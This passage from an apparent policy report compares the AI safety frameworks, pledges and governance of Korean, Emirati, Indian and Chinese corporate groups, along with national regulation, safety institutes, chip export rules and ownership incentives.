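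Hiring auditors is only a partial answer, as the certificates in China also show. The White House agreement of September 2026 commits six American companies to outside evaluation, and groups elsewhere may copy it. Those groups' auditors would need access to unreleased models and to the people who test them, and someone other than the developer would have to act on bad findings. Otherwise, the developer could treat the audit the way some factories treated ISO certification.

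Anyone with enough computing power can download and test a model with open weights without asking the developer, whereas a buyer needs permission to enter a factory. Some of Alibaba's conduct is therefore easier to examine than that of a developer that keeps its weights secret. But outside researchers can start testing only when the weights are public, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

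Home governments have the power to demand access to models before release, and their safety institutes have at least some of the necessary skill. In countries where large groups depend on officials, a government request would be hard to refuse. Officials could ask for records of which tests a developer ran, what it found and who approved the release, and repeat a few of the tests themselves. These checks would require developers to do the safety work they report.

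## Case studies: Korean groups

Samsung, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver and KT are all regulated by the South Korean government, but their safety commitments differ widely. Samsung and Naver signed the Seoul commitments, while the other three joined only the easier corporate pledge. Naver also wrote the clearest rule against releasing a dangerous AI system in 2024, but left it out of a new framework in July 2026.

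Comparing companies in one country removes differences in law and national politics, but it does not isolate the effect of ownership, because the five companies are also in different businesses. Samsung makes phones and chips, Naver runs a search engine, and SK Telecom and KT run telephone networks.

### Naver's two frameworks

Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after it signed the Seoul commitments. Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) covers two kinds of severe risk. One is loss of control, which it defines as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons with AI.

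To watch for loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough measure of performance. For misuse, it sorted systems by their purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
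| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver's rule in the bottom right cell resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce enough, but it covers only deployment. Naver also did not define a "high" need for safeguards in measurable terms or say what would happen if a quarterly check found signs of a loss of control. Other developers are vague too, and all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

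Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published on 7 July 2026, is about services instead of models. Naver says this is because its products now combine several models, some from other companies, so the danger can come from the combination or from how people use it. The framework identifies nine kinds of risk by combining three groups to protect (users, the public and the wider AI service ecosystem) with three things to protect for each group (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination).

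Naver applies its strictest treatment to services in sensitive fields that could have a large impact. It assesses their impact before launch and continues to evaluate their safety afterwards. The framework no longer has a category of systems that Naver will not deploy, and it no longer includes the quarterly evaluations, the sixfold trigger or the loss-of-control category. Naver still uses test results to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but the framework does not specify what level would count as a failure.

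The new version has some advantages. It covers shopping agents and other systems that act for users, which hardly existed as products in 2024, and the organisation behind it is better defined. Naver set up an AI Safety Center in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The centre guides and supports the service teams that apply the framework, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, as in 2024.

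It is unclear whether Naver's 2024 framework still applies. Naver now calls it a beta version, which suggests that the new framework replaced it. But the cover of the 2024 document names the AI Safety Center as its manager, so Naver must have updated at least the cover after it created the centre. It may regard both documents as current. The 2024 framework's 10% score for quality doesn't apply to the new one, which came out after the graders had finished.

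### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. Samsung tests each model with public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and compares the results with those of other models. A red team then attacks the model in an isolated environment. If the testers find a problem, the developers choose a remedy, such as retraining the model or switching to a safer one, and the testers plan another assessment.

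Samsung does not set a test result that would prevent a release, and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. These omissions are understandable for a model small enough to run on a phone, which is unlikely to give expert help with a weapon. But the Seoul commitments, which Samsung signed, also cover any frontier model it might run in a data centre.

Samsung's *AI Ethics*, a web page last updated in June 2026, describes a somewhat broader system. Samsung checks its generative AI for "dangerous information" as well as bias and privacy leaks. A council with members from its AI strategy, research and compliance teams oversees this work and reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung does not mention a role for the board or for Lee Jae-yong, the executive chairman and head of the owner family. The Korea Standards Association has also certified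 the appliance division's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but this certificate, like the older ISO ones, mainly shows that the division has procedures.

On the same page, Samsung presents its safety framework as part of fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge". That name appears to refer to the less demanding corporate pledge that Samsung also joined in May 2024. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though the British government lists Samsung Electronics as a signatory. Samsung may just have been imprecise about the name, since the two documents came out a day apart. But if its staff were working from the less demanding pledge, that would explain why their framework has no thresholds.

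### LG's reviews of its own projects

LG AI Research did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it has published more figures about its internal safety work than Samsung or Naver did in their frameworks. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) reports that reviews of about 60 AI projects identified 219 potential risks.

Each review has five stages. The project team answers a survey about the project, identifies specific risks, and chooses remedies. It then gives each remedy a priority, a deadline and a person in charge. At the end of the project, LG checks whether the team did what it had planned. Teams carried out 82% of the remedies in 2025, up from 81% the year before. LG says most of the rest were unfinished because teams had postponed projects or moved the work to a later phase.

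Few of these risks were the kind that the Seoul commitments address. Problems with data, such as unrepresentative samples and possible copyright violations, made up 60%. Another 13% concerned the models themselves, but these were mostly about open-source licences and the difficulty of explaining a model's answers. LG counts misuse by users as a system risk. System risks made up 18% of the total, and unclear responsibilities accounted for 14 of those 18 percentage points:

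18% − 14% = 4%, and 4% × 219 ≈ 9 risks

At most about nine of the 219 risks could therefore have been about misuse, and some of those nine probably concerned unreliable systems instead.

LG tests its models' answers against 226 risk categories: 55 on human rights and dignity, 75 on social order, 60 on sensitive Korean subjects such as relations with North Korea, and 36 on future risks such as losing control of AI. An answer that violates any of a category's five criteria counts as inappropriate. Teams inside and outside LG also try to get around the models' safeguards in six languages.

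At LG, a committee of internal executives makes the final decisions on ethical issues. LG's account of its reviews includes no threshold for stopping a release. The reviews produce a list of tasks with deadlines, which is useful for fixing a dataset but does not specify what LG would do about a danger it could not fix.

The report also shows how a business group can share expertise. Ethics officers from the main LG affiliates meet every quarter to compare problems and solutions. LG AI Research is also an authorised assessor for the IEEE, an engineering association that certifies AI products. It assessed a home hub made by LG Electronics, which became the first AI product to receive the IEEE certificate. LG AI Research probably understood the product well, but it shared a group and a brand with LG Electronics, so a bad result would have hurt them both.

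### KT and SK Telecom

KT's main public document is the *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), written by the company's Responsible AI Center and last revised on 29 September 2025. It sorts risks into eleven categories, including violence, privacy and weaponization. The weaponization category includes cyberattacks, sabotage of infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

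KT asks a model harmful questions in Korean, and several evaluators rate each answer from 0 (safe) to 3. If the evaluators disagree too much, KT repeats the evaluation. It also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. KT has released a filter that other developers can use to block harmful answers.

This method grades individual answers carefully, but a rule for stopping a release would also need a limit on how many unsafe answers a model may give. The KT researchers acknowledge that organisations often treat responsible AI as optional and neglect it when trying to improve performance or meet a deadline.

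SK Telecom is the hardest of the five to assess. METR's index does not include a safety framework from the company. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) introduces its model with 688 billion parameters. SK Telecom's in-house benchmark for practical services has 1,800 questions on common sense, following instructions, long documents, and science and mathematics. None of these categories is about safety, but the company may well test safety in other ways, so their absence is only weak evidence of how careful it is.

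The table compares the five developers.

| Developer | Pledges of May 2024 | Main safety document | Rule that would stop a release | Who decides | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Seoul commitments and corporate pledge | Framework for on-device AI | None | Committee chaired by the chief executive | Undated; announced by February 2025 |
| Naver | Seoul commitments and corporate pledge | Framework for AI services | In the 2024 version only | Board or its risk committee | July 2026 |
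| LG AI Research | Corporate pledge | Accountability report | None described | Committee of internal executives | February 2026 |
| KT | Corporate pledge | Technical report on responsible AI | Severity scale for single answers | Unclear | September 2025 |
| SK Telecom | Corporate pledge | None in METR's index | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The safety tests of K-EXAONE 2.0

LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026. With 750 billion parameters, it was the largest AI model developed in South Korea. Anyone can download its weights and use them commercially.

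LG AI Research's main documentation for K-EXAONE 2.0, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, includes the results of 24 tests, two of them on safety. The model scored 99.8 on KGC-Safety, which covers LG's 226 risk categories, and 89.5 on ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive situations. Its predecessor scored 96.1 and 60.9.

Both are large improvements. The failure rate on KGC-Safety fell from 3.9% to 0.2%. But KGC-Safety measures whether a model responds properly to harmful requests, not how much it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon if it did not refuse. LG reported no test of these dangerous capabilities in the model's documentation or release announcement. It refers readers to a separate technical report for detailed results, so it may have tested more than these two pages show.

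The difference between refusing and being unable to help matters especially for a model with open weights, because people who download it can retrain it until it stops refusing, and LG cannot take back their copies. If the model had a dangerous ability, a score of 99.8 would offer little protection against someone willing to retrain it.

LG also designed KGC-Safety itself. The test has 2,260 questions based on the same 226 categories that LG's red teams use, and LG trains its models on what those teams find. A model trained this way should do well on KGC-Safety even if it has never seen the exact questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82.8 and Qwen3.5 scored 92.0, but their Chinese developers did not build them around LG's list. The scores are therefore better evidence that LG fixed the problems it looked for than that its model is generally safer than the others.

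A test of dangerous capabilities might well have found nothing alarming. By LG's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat K-EXAONE 2.0 on 21 of the 22 non-safety tests, so someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could probably find a more capable open model. LG could reasonably argue, as some Western developers now do, that its model adds little to the existing danger, but general tests of mathematics and coding are only indirect evidence for this.

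By the same figures, K-EXAONE 2.0 appears to be too far behind the leading models to count as a frontier model under the Seoul commitments. LG nevertheless describes it as "frontier-scale" and wants to compete with the leading developers. If LG succeeds, it will need to test for dangerous capabilities before it releases the weights.

### What the national contest rewards

LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 for the science ministry's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a multi-round contest. According to The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0*, the project aims to produce models developed from scratch with domestic technology. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver in the first round because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

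Performance also matters. A co-head of LG AI Research described the ability to compete with the world's frontier models as the project's central objective. The lab included the contest's official criteria among its 24 tests and prepared a public platform for the second round so people could judge how useful the model was in practice.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute evaluated the safety of models in the contest, according to its head, Kim Myung-joo, in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. This is the best example so far of a Korean public body checking large groups' models. It is unclear how much the results count towards winning, or whether a bad result would disqualify a model.

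In a contest with fixed rounds, a company that spent three more months on safety tests might miss a round and could lose public support and prestige to a competitor. This makes a symbolic safety framework more attractive, as in the earlier example of officials with a deadline.

LG has other reasons to please the government. The interior ministry chose an earlier LG model, EXAONE 4.5, to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and the food and drug ministry uses it to help review new medicines. These contracts also give the government a simple way to improve safety without waiting for a new law, because a ministry can refuse to buy a model until its developer shows that it has passed particular tests.

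### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to accidents. The decree that accompanied the law set the threshold for these duties at 10^26 calculations during training, along with other conditions.

K-EXAONE 2.0 is almost certainly below that threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each active parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. To reach the threshold, LG would have had to train it on:

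10^26 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^14, or 450 trillion tokens

Developers of large open models usually report training on tens of trillions of tokens. Even with 50 trillion tokens, training K-EXAONE 2.0 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations, a ninth of the threshold. LG made the model by enlarging its predecessor, so the earlier training should count too, but the predecessor was smaller and its training would not make up the difference. SK Telecom's 688-billion-parameter model is probably below the threshold as well. If so, the law's strictest safety duties don't apply to any model from these five companies.

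The Act has more influence on ordinary AI services. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which is used in sensitive fields, and Naver uses the Act's definition to decide which services need its strictest treatment. This may partly explain why Naver changed its framework. The law gave it a good reason to manage the risks of services in sensitive fields, but no new reason to keep checking its models for a loss of control. Alibaba and Z.ai seem to have responded similarly to Chinese law, by concentrating on what the state required.

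The penalties are also light. The government can fine a company up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for ignoring an order to correct a violation, but it said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The attention an official order would attract would probably deter a company the size of Samsung more than the fine.

### The AI Safety Institute's powers and budget

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. It had only six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 at its British counterpart and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Six people can test a few models in a contest but could hardly keep up with every important release from five large developers.

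The institute also lacks the right to see a model before release. Kim Myung-joo named this as one of its main problems, since companies do not give evaluators access just because they want it. Kim wants to secure access through new rules and diplomacy. Even with access, the institute cannot license a model or stop its release. It gives its findings to companies and the government, who decide what to do.

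Some companies do cooperate with the institute. It helped evaluate AI systems for Kakao and the National Assembly before deployment. It has also asked the government for a shared facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test risky systems. Companies might welcome the facility because it would save them money. It would also give the institute's evaluators more contact with unreleased models.

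The science ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI models, computing and data in 2027, but only 27.4 billion won on safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the ratio would be 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. The safety budget also has to pay for work on deepfakes and ethics, so even less is available for testing models for severe risks.

Chips cost far more than evaluators, so the ratio alone does not prove that safety is underfunded. The ministry's programme to buy graphics processors accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and the safety budget is growing by 36%. But the budget is consistent with the government's stated priorities. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national action plan, sets the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategy areas include obtaining AI models and reforming regulation,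 but none is named after safety.

### The July 2026 deals with American companies

Foreign customers could demand more than the Korean government does. On 24 July 2026, during a visit by President Lee Jae Myung to San Francisco, Korean and American companies agreed to pursue chip and AI partnerships worth $950 billion. Nam (2026), in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*, gives the main terms:

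- Samsung Electronics signed a $200 billion memorandum with Broadcom, under which it will supply memory chips and manufacture processors until 2030.
- SK signed a letter of intent with Nvidia, worth over $500 billion, that covers data centres and memory. SK Telecom will receive Nvidia's processors and plans to build a 2-gigawatt data centre, the largest in the country.
- Samsung SDS, the group's computer services company, will help Korean businesses and other Samsung affiliates use Anthropic's Claude.

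The reported terms include no safety conditions for AI models. The Broadcom and Nvidia agreements, which make up about three quarters of the total, are preliminary. The companies may add conditions when they turn them into contracts, but they have little reason to. Broadcom needs Samsung's chips to work and arrive on time, which doesn't depend on the safety of the AI on Samsung's phones. Nvidia has signed the Seoul commitments, but in this deal it is selling processors, and strict safety requirements for customers could send buyers elsewhere.

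Samsung and SK have some of the most demanding customers in the world, but those customers inspect chips and have little influence on how the groups test their AI models. The foreign buyers who checked Chinese factories had more influence over the conduct at issue in that case.

The agreement with Anthropic is a little different because it concerns an AI model. Samsung companies that use Claude will have to follow Anthropic's usage rules, and their engineers may learn about safeguards. But those rules do not apply to models that Samsung develops itself. If Samsung's affiliates come to rely on Claude for difficult work, Samsung may have less need to build its own frontier model, and its narrow framework would then matter less.

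The deals give SK more to gain from rapid AI development. The group sells memory to companies that train large models and is planning a huge data centre that will need customers. A global slowdown in AI development would hurt both businesses. SK's owner therefore has a reason to be wary of strict limits on frontier AI, even if SK Telecom's own model never comes close to those limits.

### What differs between the groups

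Ownership does not explain which of the five signed the Seoul commitments. Samsung signed, but LG and SK, which are also family-controlled groups, did not. Naver signed and KT did not, though neither company has a classic controlling family.

The companies' businesses are a better guide to what they published. Samsung wrote about AI on devices, Naver about online services, and LG about research projects and the models it gives away. Each company dealt mainly with risks its own customers might notice. KT's weaponization category, LG's list of future risks and Naver's 2024 framework include severe risks to the public, but none of the three companies centres its current policy on such risks.

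One difference does match ownership. Naver's board makes the final decision, while Samsung and LG leave it to executives. This would fit controlling families preferring to keep important decisions away from directors who might oppose them, but with only three companies, it could also be a coincidence. A board can also approve a risky release as easily as an executive can.

The pledges each group signed were a poor guide to how much evidence of implementation it reported. LG signed only the easier pledge, yet it reported how many projects it reviewed and how many remedies its teams completed. Samsung signed both pledges but gave no comparable figures in its framework. Family ownership cannot account for this difference because both are family firms, although LG's case resembles the finding that such firms often promise less on the environment than they deliver.

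The similarities between the companies are probably due more to national conditions. The government rewards capable domestic models, the law's special safety duties apply only above a threshold that none of the companies' models is likely to have reached, and the country's safety institute is small and cannot require companies to give it access. Even a company that cares about severe risks therefore has little to gain from testing for them before its competitors do. The science ministry could change this quickly by requiring every entrant in the contest to pass a test of dangerous capabilities. LG and SK Telecom would then have a strong reason to run one, whether or not they ever signed the Seoul commitments.

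## Case studies: groups in the Gulf, India and China

G42, in Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments and published a full safety framework. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed but had not published a framework by December 2025. Reliance and Tata in India, and Alibaba and Tencent in China, never signed.

American export controls on chips may explain part of this pattern. G42 needed the US government's permission to buy the best chips, and had a good chance of getting it if it looked trustworthy. Indian groups can buy the same chips without a licence. Chinese groups face strict limits, and there is no sign that adopting a safety framework would loosen them.

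### G42's owners and its framework

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. G42's investors include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake, and Microsoft, according to 界面's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026). G42 sells cloud computing, runs data centres and builds AI applications. It has also trained its own models, such as the Arabic language model Jais.

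G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. It sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities, one biological and the other related to cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology training develop a weapon, or help design new weapons that could do much more damage.

Each threshold determines how strong G42's safeguards must be. The table combines the descriptions that METR quotes from the framework with G42's own summary.

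| Level | Safeguards against misuse | Security of the model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic; nothing new for catastrophic risks | Open release possible |
| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated attempts to get around them | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
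| 4 | Safeguards withstand attempts backed by a state | Maximum protection |

G42 must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, and must restrict the model's deployment if it cannot reach the necessary level of safeguards against misuse. Restricting deployment is weaker than the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model at all, because G42 could still sell it to selected customers.

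G42 also promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model has reached the current one. This lets the framework keep up with technology, but G42 would set the next limit when it already had a dangerous model and a commercial reason to release it.

For now, the framework may require little of G42. A model with few hazardous capabilities falls under level 1, which requires no new safeguards. Jais probably belongs there, because it is a specialised Arabic model that is less capable than the leading models. The framework covers G42's own models, but much of G42's business is renting computers to other companies. The most capable models in its data centres are likely to belong to these customers, who have their own safety policies or none.

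The governance board that oversees the framework consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four hold posts at G42, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. They refer serious breaches to G42's executive leadership, so everyone who judges a breach works for the company. The framework provides for a yearly external review, but that review is meant to check whether the framework is adequate and to compare G42's practices with industry standards.

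*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave G42 high marks for these committees and outside reviews. Neither shows what would happen if Sheikh Tahnoon wanted to release a model and the four executives did not. G42 recognises the UAE's AI ministry as its overseer, but the ministry would find it hard to overrule Sheikh Tahnoon, who is the president's brother.

### What G42 has carried out

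G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) is the best evidence of implementation. It describes a review committee that serves every company in the group and can halt a project "in extreme cases". Product teams must assess risks before development starts and again before launch. If a committee finds the risk too high and the team cannot reduce it, the project does not go ahead.

Few groups have described a central safety body with as much power as this one. At least on paper, it can interfere in an affiliate's business, which a Korean corporate foundation cannot do.

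Parts of the system were unfinished. The responsible AI council, the highest body in the structure, had written its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", so it had probably done little work by then. G42 was still planning external audits eight months after it announced the framework. It had scheduled red-teaming and monitoring for months 6 to 12 of a three-phase rollout, so some of this delay was to be expected.

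G42's figures are more about preparation than results. It says that 92% of its full-time employees completed basic training in AI risks and that its checklist for buying AI systems has more than forty questions, but it does not say how many projects the committees reviewed, changed or stopped. Its examples of testing are benchmarks for medical models and for Arabic writing, with no results from tests of biological or cyber capabilities. LG AI Research, which never signed the Seoul commitments, gave outsiders more numbers to check.

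G42's documents are also inconsistent about what the framework covers. According to the transparency report, the framework's thresholds cover biological, cyber and autonomous decision-making risks. The framework itself has only the biological and cyber thresholds, and the summary on G42's website lists autonomous operation as a potential future addition. This may be a drafting mistake, but as written, the framework has no autonomy threshold that could stop a model.

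Business leaders can also ask for exceptions to G42's responsible AI policy. They must get approval in advance, and any temporary exception needs a plan for returning to compliance. Most large companies have a procedure like this. G42's would be more reassuring if the company published the number of exceptions and the reasons for them, which it could do in the yearly updates it has promised.

### Microsoft's investment and American chips

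Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible AI. Microsoft signed the commitments in Seoul and later published a framework, so G42 had a major investor that was familiar with such commitments and had a reputation to protect. G42 has since founded a responsible AI research institute with Microsoft and a local university.

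The timing suggests that the investment influenced G42's decision to sign, but American officials' main worry was China. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that licences to sell chips to companies like G42 were contentious partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A framework that protects model weights from theft addresses a small part of that concern, while rules against helping an amateur build a biological weapon do not address it.

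In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls on AI chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. The reasons it gives are the UAE's role in countering Iran, its trade and investment, and its own export controls. Other companies in the UAE can apply for the same treatment, and officials will consider American national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of compliance. A safety framework is not one of the stated criteria, although it might help an applicant look well run.

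G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, when the approval expires, or apply again. That date is 270 days after the rule took effect on 10 July, the period given in Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give the date as 10 April.

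G42 cannot meet that condition with safety work, and seems to be looking for American shareholders instead. In July, البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. In September, 界面 reported that G42 was in early talks with investors about raising billions of dollars, with the amount and form still undecided.

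Becoming a US company could change G42's safety obligations more than its safety framework did. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, its home government under the Seoul commitments would be the US government instead of the UAE government, which is closely tied to G42's owner. If G42 trained large enough models, California might also be able to fine it for breaking G42's framework. Creating a new holding company with American investors would make much less difference if the same managers stayed in Abu Dhabi.

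The July rule also weakens Washington's influence in the meantime. When each shipment needed a licence, officials could ask for something in return. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to President Trump. If personal and diplomatic ties decide who gets chips, G42 gains little by spending more on safety tests.

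The group's other companies benefit too. The Commerce Department intends to look favourably on applications from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. A gain like this for a sister company can make a pledge worthwhile for the owner even if it costs the AI firm money. But the gain depends on Washington's goodwill, which signing and publishing may help to secure without much implementation.

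### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to Abu Dhabi's government and develops the open-weight Falcon models. METR's index shows that by December 2025 the institute was ten months late with the framework it had promised in Seoul.

Abu Dhabi's rulers back both the institute and G42, so a lack of money or official support is unlikely to explain why only G42 published a framework. G42 has foreign investors and sells computing to foreign companies, while the institute is a research body funded mainly by public money and has fewer outsiders to reassure. G42 also had help from SaferAI and METR in writing its framework.

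The institute may have decided that its models were too weak to count as frontier models. Falcon 180B was among the strongest open models when it came out in 2023, but the institute's later releases were much smaller. A strict reading of the Seoul commitments would then excuse it from most of them, though G42 published a safety framework without having a frontier model either.

The American chip rule is unlikely to change the institute's position on safety frameworks. UAE government agencies now get advanced chips without a licence, but state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors do not. It is unclear whether a government research institute counts as an agency. If it does, it already has access, and if it doesn't, it can apply under the same criteria as a private company, none of which mentions a safety framework.

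### What Reliance and Tata build

The Ambani family owns about half of Reliance Industries, which owns about two thirds of Jio Platforms, India's largest mobile operator. In August 2025 Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, announced a new wholly owned AI subsidiary, Reliance Intelligence.

Most of Reliance's AI products use other companies' models. It has a joint venture with Meta that sells business tools based on Meta's Llama models, and in October 2025 its telecom subsidiary, Jio, began giving customers free access to Google's Gemini. Reliance has also supported work on Indian-language models, and in 2023 it announced plans to develop one with Nvidia. There is no sign that it is training a frontier model.

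So far, the Tata group has had no frontier model. Tata Consultancy Services adapts other companies' models for business customers and has started a data-centre business, and Tata Communications rents out computing power. Charitable trusts own about two thirds of Tata Sons, the group's holding company, so no family would get most of the profit from releasing a model early. That might make Tata more willing than other groups to accept a delay if it develops a frontier model.

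METR's index contains no safety framework from either group. Both publish sustainability reports, which Indian rules require of large listed companies, and Tata Consultancy Services advises customers on responsible AI. The reports cover topics such as privacy and bias, but they do not replace thresholds for severe risks.

Neither group has a framework, most likely because neither has a model that needs one. Their suppliers, Google and Meta, have also done some of the safety work by signing the commitments and publishing frameworks. A phone company that offers Gemini can reasonably leave tests for biological weapons risks to Google. Relying on the supplier is harder to justify with Llama, because a company that retrains an open model can weaken its safeguards, and Meta's tests would not show this.

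Microsoft's stake in G42 does not by itself explain G42's safety framework. Google and Meta, which have frameworks of their own, have together owned almost 18% of Jio Platforms since 2020, yet Jio has not adopted one. Washington demanded assurances before it let advanced chips into Abu Dhabi, but India's position is different. According to the Federal Register notice, the United States enforces its worldwide licence requirement for these chips only in certain groups of countries, and India is not in those groups. The United States kept enforcing the requirement for the UAE even after the UAE left them.

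### What could make the Indian groups adopt a framework

India's government could put a lot of pressure on both groups. Jio needs government licences and radio spectrum to run its network, and the government is paying half the cost of Tata's $11 billion chip factory in Gujarat. The government also subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about $1.2 billion. In January 2025 it chose both Jio Platforms and Tata Communications as suppliers.

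So far, officials have used this influence cautiously. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. Its guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. The New Delhi pledges of February 2026 covered usage data and testing in more languages. An Indian group that wants to please officials therefore has more reason to provide cheap computing and support Indian languages than to write about severe risks.

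A Jio share sale would probably not lead Reliance Intelligence to publish how it tests its models. Ambani said in August 2025 that Reliance aimed to list Jio in the first half of 2026. Selling shares can lead a company to publish more, but Reliance Intelligence is separate from Jio, and investors in a phone company care mainly about subscribers and prices, so they have little reason to ask about a sister company's model testing.

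The ownership structure also makes a safety framework less attractive to the Ambani family than in the earlier example, where the owner had a much smaller stake in the AI firm. The family's approximate cash-flow rights are:

Reliance Intelligence: 50% × 100% = 50%

Jio Platforms: 50% × 67% ≈ 34%

Suppose a framework would again bring the AI firm $60 million and cost it $100 million, and all the benefits for sister companies went to Jio. Adoption would pay the family only if Jio gained at least $59 million:

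0.50 × (100 − 60) / 0.34 ≈ 59

In the earlier example, sister companies had to gain only $23 million. The Ambanis cannot pass as much of the cost on to other shareholders, so they should be more careful about which commitments they accept. They also have less reason to accept one just to make the group's other companies look good.

### Chinese rules on filing and testing

Alibaba and Tencent have legal duties that are stronger than any voluntary pledge. Since August 2023, companies in mainland China have had to assess the security of a generative AI service and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before offering it to the public. In practice, officials can keep a service off the market until they are satisfied with it.

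A technical standard from early 2024 explained how to run the tests. A company needed at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It had to put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. A national standard with similar tests replaced this document in November 2025.

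Neither Samsung's framework nor the Seoul commitments set a pass mark of this kind. But the Chinese tests mostly concern the content a model generates. The 31 risks include political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and false information. The 2024 standard also warned about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but set no test for these dangers.

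The filing rules also do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally, or possibly release it only abroad, without filing it, but the Seoul commitments would still apply.

The companies' public releases follow the same priorities. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that classify prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. They check for violence, personal information and politically sensitive topics, among other categories. Tencent has released a tool that scans AI systems for security flaws. Other developers can use both, but neither company has published thresholds at which it would stop a release.

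Outsiders have filled part of this gap. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that none had crossed a red line. It could test the Qwen models without Alibaba's help because their weights were open, but only after their release, and those models are now old.

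### Cash and chips at Alibaba and Tencent

A group of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's board. Tencent's largest shareholder is the Dutch investment company Prosus, with just under a quarter of the shares, but Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, still runs the company. Alibaba and Tencent each have several large businesses that can pay for AI.

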